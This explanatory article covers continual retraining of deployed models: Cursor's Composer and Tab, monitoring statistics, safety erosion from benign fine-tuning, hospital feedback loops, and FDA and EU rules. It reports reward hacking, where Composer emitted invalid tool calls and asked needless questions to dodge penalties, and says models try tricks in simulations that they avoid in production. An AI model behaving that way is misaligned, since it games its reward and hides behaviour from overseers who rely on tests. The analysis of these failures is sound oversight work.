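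## Cursor's Composer, a coding model retrained on its own use

The software company Cursor has kept training its coding model, Composer, after release, using what programmers did with the model's output as training data. It has updated the model as often as every five hours, whereas OpenAI's 2026 updates to its Instant models came a month or more apart.

Composer is an agent inside Cursor's code editor that reads and edits files and runs commands to carry out a programmer's request. In March 2026, Cursor published its account of how it retrains Composer on its own use, a method it calls real-time reinforcement learning. SpaceX bought Cursor that August and renamed the editor Grok Build around the start of December, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026).

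### From one checkpoint to the next

User feedback comes late in Composer's training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights, continued its pretraining on text that was mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model has to be good before real-time training can begin, because programmers would abandon a bad one and give no feedback.

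*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor repeatedly retrains the model on its own use. Cursor serves a checkpoint, one saved version of the model's weights, and the editor records how users respond to it. After collecting billions of tokens of these interactions, Cursor's software turns the responses into rewards, which the training program uses to calculate how to adjust all the weights. Cursor then runs regression tests on the new checkpoint to look for tasks it does worse than before. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts again.

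Cursor keeps the details of the reward secret. Cassano says only that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a particular output.

The company wants real users because they are the hardest part of a coding session to simulate. Users were also hard to simulate in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, where GPT-4o playing a patient did much better than real people did. But each task from a real user provides less information for training. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the training program can favour whatever the successful attempts did differently. A real request produces only one attempt. A failure could mean that the model did badly or that the task was very hard, so the program needs a large batch of requests to average out such differences.

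### Why the data have to be fresh

Data are on-policy if the model that produced them is the same version that the training program is about to update. Cursor had already built a faster loop for Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain that the loop relies on the policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise the average reward J:

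∇J = E[R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here s is the situation (such as the state of the user's code), a is the model's action, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes that action in that situation. The program raises the probability of each recorded action in proportion to its reward. The average is correct only if the actions come from the current model.

Suppose a model can either edit the code, which earns 0.8 on average, or ask a question, which earns 0.6. It now edits 90% of the time, and training should raise that share. The formula gives a rare action a larger push each time it occurs. On-policy data offset this by containing few examples of that action. If the data come from an older version that asked questions half the time, they contain five times as many questions as they should. If the probability of editing is a standard logistic function of one weight,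 the correct gradient is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.6), or +0.018. The old data give 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or −0.23, so training on them would make the model edit less.

Developers can reweight old data to correct for this, but the correction gets noisier as the two versions differ more. In its simulated training, Cursor accepts slightly stale data to keep its processors busy. In the real-time loop, it keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, which Cassano says leaves processors idle for long periods. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say stale data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

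### What the A/B tests measured

Cursor ran A/B tests of the method on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give no baseline rates, sample sizes or margins of error, and don't say whether the percentages are relative changes.

If the reported changes are relative, and 5% of requests originally led to a dissatisfied message, the rate fell to about 4.84%. Reliably detecting a difference that small takes roughly 300,000 requests for each version. A popular editor can probably collect that many, because users supply the reactions for free.

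Finding out whether the code was correct is much harder. Programmers may keep an edit that contains a security flaw, and they won't send a dissatisfied message about a flaw they haven't noticed. Cursor also trains Composer on user reactions, so we should expect measures of those reactions to improve even if the code is no more correct. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well in its A/B test for a similar reason.

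### Two cases of reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the training score by behaviour that the score was not meant to reward. Both of Cursor's examples involve ways for the model to avoid a penalty by not attempting the task, which can be a good thing if the developer plans for it. For Tab, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

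0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should stay silent whenever p is below 25%. This is the same reasoning that sets a confidence threshold in a test with a penalty for wrong answers. The Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all the benefit came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

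Cursor accidentally gave Composer a similar way to avoid penalties. To read a file or run a command, the model has to write a tool call in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so invalid calls brought no penalty. On tasks where the model usually failed, penalties made genuine attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, invalid calls became more likely, and Composer began to produce them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data and counting them as bad outcomes.

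The second case was harder to recognise because a good assistant should ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so asking a question carried no risk of a penalty for bad code, and nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often. The model put off risky edits by asking questions, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say that its rate of editing would have dropped sharply if they had left the reward alone. They noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

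### Do real users expose such tricks sooner?

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues accept that real-time training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects data and calculates rewards. But they argue that the hacking is also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users have work to finish and will object, which in effect gives the company a bug report for each attempted hack.

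This has some support. Cassano says models sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production. Training on real sessions removes that difference, and a programmer who gets a broken tool call instead of working code will soon complain or leave.

Cursor's examples are weaker evidence. In the first, the company discarded the sessions in which users had reason to complain, so their complaints could not affect the reward. In the second, staff found the problem by watching the rate of editing, which they could also have done in a simulation. During Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor noticed that the model had started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal, and added rewards to correct such habits.

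The company also argues that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. This is true by definition, but reward hacking happens when the reward doesn't capture what users want. Users are good at exposing faults that annoy them immediately, but worse at exposing flattery or a bug that appears a month later. If Cursor releases a checkpoint every five hours, it could have replaced the model that wrote the bug more than 140 times by then.

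Cassano expects the loop to slow down as agents take on longer tasks. Users will then respond less often, but they will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit, which should make some hidden faults easier to catch.

### Too few checks for each checkpoint

Suppose a company has experts check 500 of a model's outputs each day. If it deploys four checkpoints a day, each one gets 125 checks. With a true error rate of 2%, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling noise, is

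√(0.02 × 0.98/125) = 0.0125

or 1.25 percentage points. The experts should find two or three errors on average. If the next checkpoint has an error rate of 4%, they should find five. But a model with a 2% error rate will produce five or more errors in 125 checks about 11% of the time, and a model with a 4% rate will produce two or fewer about 12% of the time. The company could easily miss a doubling of the error rate, or see one that hadn't happened. Even a clean result would leave room for an error rate of about 2.4%, by the rule of three.

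The company would need about 1,140 checks on each checkpoint, nine times as many as it has, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change from 2% to 4% at the usual 5% significance threshold.

It could instead combine the results from several checkpoints. A long window reduces the noise, but most of its results come from versions the company has already replaced. Suppose the error rate rises by 0.1 points with each checkpoint. An estimate from a window of w checkpoints then has a standard error of about 1.25/√w points and lags behind the current error rate by 0.1 × (w − 1)/2 points. The last column below combines these two errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

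| Checkpoints in window | Standard error (points) | Lag (points) | Combined error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 4 (one day) | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 28 (one week) | 0.24 | 1.35 | 1.37 |

In this example, the best window is seven checkpoints, and using a whole week of results is worse than using the newest checkpoint alone. But to choose the right window, the company would have to know how fast the error rate was changing, which is what it is trying to measure. If the rate jumped, the best window would contain only the checkpoints since the jump.

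Regression tests avoid some of the noise because they give every version the same tasks. Cursor's main regression test, CursorBench, uses tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. This makes CursorBench more realistic, and Cursor said the test avoided contamination because its tasks came from private sessions. However, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* later disclosed that an older copy of the company's codebase had accidentally entered the training data of Grok 4.5, a model Cursor built with SpaceX's AI division. This gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench.

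A regression test can also miss a slow decline. If each checkpoint is 0.1 points worse than the last, no single comparison will look significant, but with a new checkpoint every five hours, the loss adds up to more than three points a week. Comparing each checkpoint with one from a month earlier, as well as with the previous one, would make the decline easier to see.

### A guarantee for a model that keeps changing

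Statisticians have a method that gives a guarantee even when both the model and the questions change. It builds on conformal prediction, in which a program gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The set is large enough to include the right answer a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. A tester takes questions with known answers, scores how poorly each right answer fits the model's predictions, and finds the cut-off that about 90% of the scores fall below. For a new question, the set contains every answer that scores below the cut-off.

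This works if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Retraining the model can break that condition, and so can smaller changes. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets, changing the models' numerical precision and the randomness of their sampling while keeping the tasks the same. These changes could alter the scores enough that a test under matched settings substantially overstated how reliable the sets would be in use.

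Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the cut-off after every question. Let α be the target share of misses, here 0.1, and αₜ the share that the program aims for on question t. Let errₜ be 1 if the set misses the right answer and 0 if it includes it. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where γ controls the size of each step. With γ at 0.01, every miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which makes the next set larger. Every success raises it by 0.001, which makes the next set smaller. The two balance when there is one miss for every nine successes.

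The guarantee comes from adding up the updates over T questions. The intermediate values cancel, as the online notes *Can CP work on non exchangeable data* point out, which leaves

average of errₜ − α = (α₁ − αₜ₌ₜₒₜₐₗ₊₁)/(γT)

where the last α in the brackets is the value after all T questions. It can't fall much below zero, because at that point the program includes every possible answer and cannot miss. If α₁ is 0.1, the share of misses over 10,000 questions can therefore exceed 10% by at most 0.11 points. This holds however the questions or the model change, even if an opponent chooses them.

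But this guarantee covers only the long-run average, which is why *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual one. Suppose a long run of easy questions has raised αₜ to 0.5, so the sets have become small. If a faulty checkpoint then arrives, the program could miss about 45 times in a row before αₜ returned to 0.1. The long-run miss rate would still be close to 10%, but that would do little for the people who asked those 45 questions. A program could also reach the right average by listing every possible answer nine times out of ten and none the tenth time.

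The update also requires someone to check whether each set contained the right answer, which for a coding model could mean checking whether any of several versions of an edit was correct. If the company used acceptance by users instead, the guarantee would cover acceptance, not correctness. Late feedback causes another problem. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) argues that the effect of a delay depends on whether the feedback is still informative about the current prediction when it arrives. A bug report that takes a day to arrive describes a checkpoint from four or five versions ago.

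### Harmless training data can weaken safety training

Some changes may not show up in user reactions or coding tests. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal tasks, then programming, with 5,000 examples of each. None of this data was meant to be harmful. They measured safety with a score that combines refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of social bias.

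| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Safety score | Medical, legal and coding tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 | 46.1 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 43.6 | 62.7 | 44.8 |
| With 10% safety examples mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 | 45.2 |
| With SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 45.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning cut the safety score by more than half. The model improved greatly at its new tasks and lost only about a point on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, so a developer who looked only at those two results would have approved it. Mistral-7B-Instruct's safety score fell similarly, from 88.7 to 39.2.

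Guo and colleagues' method, SafeAnchor, uses 500 examples to find the directions of weight change that most affect safe behaviour. During later training, it removes most of each update's component in those directions. After training on each subject, it also tests the model on 200 harmful requests and briefly retrains it on safety examples if its refusal rate has fallen by more than 5%.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect after a single round of training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 12.7%, and for Llama-3.1-8B from 3.2% to 9.8%.

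Their remedy is to choose training examples by the size of the gradient, which shows how strongly each example would change the model's weights. Training on the fifth of examples with the largest gradients raised Qwen's rate to 18.4%, but training on a fifth from the middle of the range raised it to only 5.8%. Many of the large-gradient examples called for very short answers, while the model had learned to give long ones. Bach and colleagues suggest that such examples pull a model back towards its behaviour before safety training. In further tests, training on the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better, but the models scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the new tasks.

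These fixes closely resemble older remedies for catastrophic forgetting. Chen and colleagues sort those remedies into methods that replay old training data, restrict changes to important weights, or put new learning into separate parts of the network. Replay is the most direct, but it requires storing old examples, which raises privacy problems if they came from users.

Both papers fine-tuned small models, some of them several years old, on fixed datasets, while Cursor uses reinforcement learning on a much larger model. Their results are therefore not evidence that Composer has become less safe. They do give the company a reason to include harmful requests in its regression tests, since a benchmark of ordinary coding tasks could miss this kind of decline.

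### The case for continuing to learn

A company could avoid all these problems by freezing the model, but the model's performance could still get worse. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that an imperfect system should keep learning if it still receives a usable reward after release. They exempt cases where further learning can't help, such as a program that has completely solved checkers.

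They give four reasons why a fixed model falls behind. The world changes by itself, as when a software library gets a new version. The model's own actions change the inputs it receives next, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. The people in charge may change their goals, and new situations keep arising that no finite training set could cover. Freezing the model keeps f constant in the error rate R(f), but p, the population of questions, can still change.

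Their clearest success is at the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began using reinforcement learning to update how it matched drivers with riders. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Lyft reported more than $30 million in extra annual revenue and shorter waits for riders. It had tested the system extensively before the worldwide launch by switching between the old and new methods. Its engineers still wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

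The Lyft example depends on a reward that closely matches the company's goal. Lyft can record whether a ride takes place and time the pickup. A user's decision to keep an edit is weaker evidence that the code is correct, so the argument is weaker for Composer. Behdin and colleagues also cite the higher acceptance rate of Cursor's Tab model. This shows that training on user reactions helped, but not that the training has to continue every two hours. To test this, Cursor could freeze one copy of the model, keep training another, and compare them several months later.

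A company can also retrain on user data but release the result less often. With one release a month, 500 checks a day would give about 15,000 checks on a single checkpoint, and the standard error at a 2% error rate would fall from 1.25 percentage points to 0.11. But users would wait up to a month for the model to learn about a new library, and any fault that got through the tests could stay in use for as long unless the company withdrew the release early.

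## Hospital and medical software that is changed after approval

A hospital model that works well can spoil its own training data. Suppose a model warns doctors that a patient is likely to die, so they start treatment earlier and the patient survives. The hospital's records now show that a patient with dangerous readings survived. If the hospital retrains the model on those records, this patient counts as a false alarm, and the model will predict a lower risk for the next patient with the same readings.

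An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have dangerous readings, and half of those 200 would die without extra treatment. The first model, trained on old records, correctly estimates their risk of death at 50%. It warns doctors about every patient whose risk is above 30%, so they treat all 200, which prevents 60% of the deaths. The hospital then retrains the model each year on the past year's records.

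| Year | Predicted risk with dangerous readings | Warning | Deaths among the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Yes | 40 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 100 |
| 3 | 50% | Yes | 40 |

The model for year 2 fits its training records, in which 20% of these patients died. But it gives no warnings, so deaths rise to 100 again, and the next model relearns the original risk. The weights stay fixed within each year, so this is the slow form of continued learning.

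The hospital could do better by recording who got the extra treatment. If doctors had acted on only half of the warnings, 20 of the 100 treated patients and 50 of the 100 untreated ones would have died, and the untreated group would still show the 50% risk. This works only if the two groups were otherwise alike, but doctors probably treat the sickest patients first. If they act on every warning, there is no untreated group to learn from.

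### A simulation on intensive-care records

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this feedback using 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the models and how well the resulting treatment worked. They set each model to catch 90% of the patients who had the predicted event, then measured its specificity, the share of the other patients it correctly did not flag.

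In the first scenario, the hospital used a model that predicted deaths and retrained it once on the resulting records. The model lost 9–39% of its specificity. If its specificity had started at 80%, false alarms would have risen from 200 to between about 270 and 510 per 1,000 patients who survived.

In the second scenario, the hospital used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict deaths. The new model's specificity was 8–15% lower, even though nobody had yet acted on its predictions. In the third scenario, the hospital used both models at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1–28%.

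The ranges are wide because they depend on assumptions about clinicians and treatments, and hospitals rarely know in advance which assumptions will hold. The study therefore shows that retraining can do serious harm, but not how often it does. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every setting. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the researchers advised developers to simulate their updating strategy at each hospital and to track when predictions influence care.

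Hospitals still have good reasons to retrain their models. ACP Internist also describes a hospital that temporarily turned off its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19 because its patients had changed. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model that predicted which emergency patients would need a bed. Over six simulated years, from 2018 to 2023, when a random patient who was admitted was compared with a random patient who went home, the original model gave the admitted patient the higher risk 87.5% of the time. Retraining it every six months raised this to 89.3%. Doctors do not seem to have acted on these predictions, and predicting that a patient will need a bed does little to prevent it, so the retrained models probably learned from cleaner data than those in Vaid and colleagues' simulation.

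### Performative prediction

Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. In the usual definition of an error rate, the population p stays the same whatever the model does. Here it depends on the model, so let D(θ) be the population that results when a model with weights θ is in use. The model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model again. In compact form, the stable weights θ* satisfy

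θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ*)

where z is one case, ℓ is the loss, and argmin picks the weights with the lowest average loss.

The hospital in the invented example has no stable model. Any predicted risk above 30% leads to treatment and a death rate of 20%, and any lower prediction leads to one of 50%, so the prediction never matches the result. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped roughly like a bowl with one lowest point) and the data respond gradually enough to changes in the model. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. The warning threshold breaks the last condition, because moving the prediction from 29% to 31% changes the treatment of all 200 patients.

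Now suppose that doctors respond gradually, and that the share of these patients they treat equals the predicted risk q. The death rate is then

0.5 × (1 − 0.6q) = 0.5 − 0.3q

Starting from a prediction of 50%, retraining gives 35%, then 39.5%, then about 38.2%, and settles at about 38.5%, where the prediction matches the death rate. A hospital that checked the model would find it perfectly calibrated for these patients, even though half of them would die without treatment. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors of this kind more generally. Their predictions shape the outcomes, yet no efficient test can tell the predictions from the true outcomes. The paper also raises the question of whether such predictors are valuable.

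A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest possible loss, either. If the hospital uses the Brier score, a prediction of about 40.6% scores slightly better than the stable one, even though only 37.8% of the patients then die. The higher prediction prompts more treatment, which makes survival more common and therefore easier to predict. A model that gave everyone a 100% risk would save the most lives, because under this treatment rule all the patients would be treated and the death rate would fall to 20%, but its Brier score would be terrible.

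### Planned changes in the United States

A locked algorithm gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version, while an adaptive one changes as it processes new cases. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices with machine learning by June 2026. They describe marketed devices as "generally locked", and no authorised device seems to change its own weights in use.

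A locked device can still change through new releases. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a change to an approved device generally requires another submission to the FDA. No new submission is needed if the change follows a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA reviews with the original application, and the device remains safe and effective.

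FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan (PCCP) have three parts. A description of modifications lists what the maker may change, such as retraining the model on images from a new type of scanner. A modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. An impact assessment covers the benefits and risks. The guidance is not legally binding. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a PCCP is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

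Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, studied 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43, or 5.4%, had a predetermined change control plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. For about 12 of the 43, the public record lacked at least one of four elements: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment or the plan for telling users. Dabek and colleagues found that the process was open to makers with different levels of experience, but could not identify what kept other makers from using it.

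### An update to a lung-scan program

Fibresolve, a program from the company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024. IMVARIA then used its change plan to add a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Neither version learns from patients while in use.

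In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The patient counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the program flagged, out of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
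| Other patients whom it correctly left unflagged, out of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan had set a non-inferiority margin of 10 points, so the company had to rule out a larger decline. Version 2 passed easily, because the worst plausible declines were 1.2 and 0.5 points. The comparison doesn't show that version 2 is better, since both intervals include zero. A 10-point margin is generous for a program that finds only 41% of cases, although the plan also required the first measure to exceed 30% and the second to exceed 80%.

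The choice of which version to compare an update with matters more over many updates. The PCCP framework compares each update with the version the FDA originally authorised. This limits slow decline of the kind that could build up across the checkpoints of Cursor's Composer.

The test patients came from registries and trials that ran between 2005 and 2018. This makes the comparison between versions fair but less informative about today's patients. An advantage of old records is that Fibresolve cannot have influenced them. A company that tests an update on recent patients gets a more current population, but some of their outcomes may depend on the results their doctors received from the earlier version. This problem is smaller for a diagnosis than for a prediction of death, because a scan program can't prevent a disease the patient already has. It could still affect who gets a biopsy, and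 so which diagnoses the hospital confirms.

Every new version also needs a new test, and Schweighofer and colleagues warn that each test gives an inadequate model another chance to pass by luck. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, and a company tests 20 such versions on independent samples, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

They suggest two ways to keep the overall chance at 5%. In fixed sequence testing, the company tests its versions in order at the usual 5% level and must stop at the first failure. The fallback procedure lets it continue after a failure by dividing the 5% among the versions in advance. If the first version is assigned 2.5% and the second 1.5%, the second is tested at 4% if the first passed and at only 1.5% if it failed. A stricter level requires stronger evidence, which usually means more patients. Neither method helps if developers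 keep adjusting the model to suit the same 300 patients.

### Learning systems in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers both frozen and learning models, because Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that may, but need not, adapt after deployment. If a high-risk system continues to learn after it goes on sale, Article 15(4) requires its provider to remove or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This rule fits a program that trains on its own mistakes better than it fits the hospital example, where the first model's warnings were correct and successful treatment distorted the records.

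Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act treats planned changes much as the FDA does. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law's requirements. A change is exempt if the provider defined it during the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. But the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be, and the concept of a substantial modification has no direct counterpart in the separate EU rules for medical devices. Afdideh and colleagues add that no EU instrument yet provides an equivalent of the FDA's plan.

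Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The EU originally intended to issue a binding template for their monitoring plans. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

The same regulation postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including many medical devices. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

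Systems already on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their makers significantly change the design. This could discourage useful updates, since a maker that improves an ageing model may lose the exemption. The effect will depend largely on whether retraining on data from new patients counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

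These rules may soon stop applying directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act's list of product laws, where most of the high-risk requirements, including Articles 15, 43 and 72, do not apply directly. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes this change as easing compliance. The July 2026 regulation made the change only for machinery.

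### How well monitoring detects decline

Reports of individual accidents are a poor way to detect a gradual decline in accuracy. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and colleagues of 943 adverse events, involving 823 AI devices, in the FDA's database from 2010 to 2023. The database does not record a slow fall in accuracy, because that does not count as an adverse event. If a program starts to miss 15% of cases instead of 10%, each missed case may look like an ordinary error to the hospital that sees it.

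Recalls catch some problems. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 devices that the FDA authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls could equally be due to faults present from the start or to a later decline. The number of devices that got worse without a recall is unknown.

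Automatic monitoring can be better at detecting a change in the patients. Afdideh and colleagues built a monitor that compares 34 measurements in a new batch of patients with those in a reference group, and tested it on sepsis records from two hospitals. With batches of 25 patients, a batch from the second hospital got a higher drift score than one from the first 82% of the time. With batches of 100 or more, it did so essentially 100% of the time. At an alarm level set in advance, the monitor raised no false alarms and caught every batch of at least 500 patients from the second hospital. Gradual changes could be harder to catch, because two hospitals may differ much more than one hospital does from month to month.

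A monitor of this kind doesn't need to know what happened to the patients, which makes it cheap and quick. Schweighofer and colleagues give a mathematical reason why it can be useful. If p is the old population of inputs and q the new one, then for a fixed model f

|err_p(f) − err_q(f)| ≤ d(p, q)

where d is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the shares of the two populations that fall in any one group. If d is 0.1, the error can change by at most 10 percentage points. But the bound assumes that the same readings still lead to the same outcomes, and successful treatment changes exactly that. In the invented hospital, the patients' readings are the same every year, so d is zero. The monitor would report no drift while the death rate among the 200 patients fell from 50% to 20%. Afdideh and colleagues leave this kind of change, called concept drift, to future work.

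They also show why a hospital needs a fixed test with known outcomes. In one engineered case, they added data from the second hospital to the training set and then checked a clean batch of new patients. The drift score was zero, but the retrained model caught only 70.2% of sepsis cases in the fixed test, down from 80.9% for the previous version. The system sent the model for human review because the rules allowed a drop of no more than 1.5 points from the first version's 72.3%.

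A hospital that monitors only how well a model ranks patients by risk can miss a decline, even when the outcomes are known. In another engineered case, with badly corrupted training data, the share of sepsis cases the model caught fell to 42.8%. Its ranking score hardly changed, at 0.912 compared with 0.922 for the first version. The model still ranked most sick patients above most healthy ones, but its risk estimates had shifted below the threshold for a warning. The hospital-admission simulation had a similar result without deliberate corruption. The original model ranked patients slightly better in the later years than in its training data, but its average daily bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

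### Why planned changes suit narrow predictors better than chatbots

A change plan makes updates testable because it fixes the task, the measure and the smallest acceptable result before anyone sees the new model. Fibresolve is meant to detect one disease, and doctors can establish the right answer for each patient. If the new model passes, the maker can release an approved type of change without another review. A plan could allow an update every month if the company had enough patients for the tests.

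A plan for a general chatbot would have to cover questions about symptoms, drug doses, test results and everything else people ask. One update can improve some of these answers and damage others, just as harmless fine-tuning lowered Llama-2's safety score. Schweighofer and colleagues leave the assessment of general models with no specific intended use to future research. According to ACP Internist's summary of an editorial published with Vaid and colleagues' study, larger language models will make it harder to monitor deployed systems and work out why they fail. The editorial also points out that language models can collapse when developers repeatedly train them on their own output, even if no doctors or patients are involved.

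A company could write a plan for one narrow use of a chatbot, such as advising people whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay at home. The right answers would be fairly clear, but the plan's modification protocol would need to include tests with people, because members of the public in the Oxford trial did much worse with the chatbots than the chatbots did alone. Recruitment for that trial took about two months, which is manageable for a yearly update but not for a model that changes every few hours.

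## What the Foundation Model Transparency Index can and cannot measure

Makers of medical software have to show a regulator how they tested it, but for a general chatbot, the public mostly depends on what the developer chooses to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they publish. Foundation models are large models that serve many purposes, including the language models behind chatbots. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the index in October 2023, and its latest edition came out in December 2025.

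The current index, described in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and labour that went into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company deals with problems. For example, a company earns one point for disclosing the size of the training data and another for providing a log of changes to the model.

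The researchers ask each company for a report on its main model. Seven companies sent one for the 2025 edition, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then send corrections and new information, and scores rose by 9.7 points on average. A company's score depends partly on how much effort it puts into this process, so a two-point gap, such as the one between Google (41) and Amazon (39), is weak evidence that one company is more transparent than the other.

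### Results from 2023 to 2025

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Company reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven company reports, six compiled by the researchers |

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports launch scores ranging from 12 for Amazon's Titan Text to 54 for Meta's Llama 2. By 2025 the gap between the lowest and highest scores had almost doubled, with Midjourney and xAI at 14 and IBM at 95. Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which like IBM sell mainly to businesses, came next. The best-known chatbot developers all scored below 50, with Anthropic at 46, OpenAI at 35, DeepSeek at 32 and Meta at 31.

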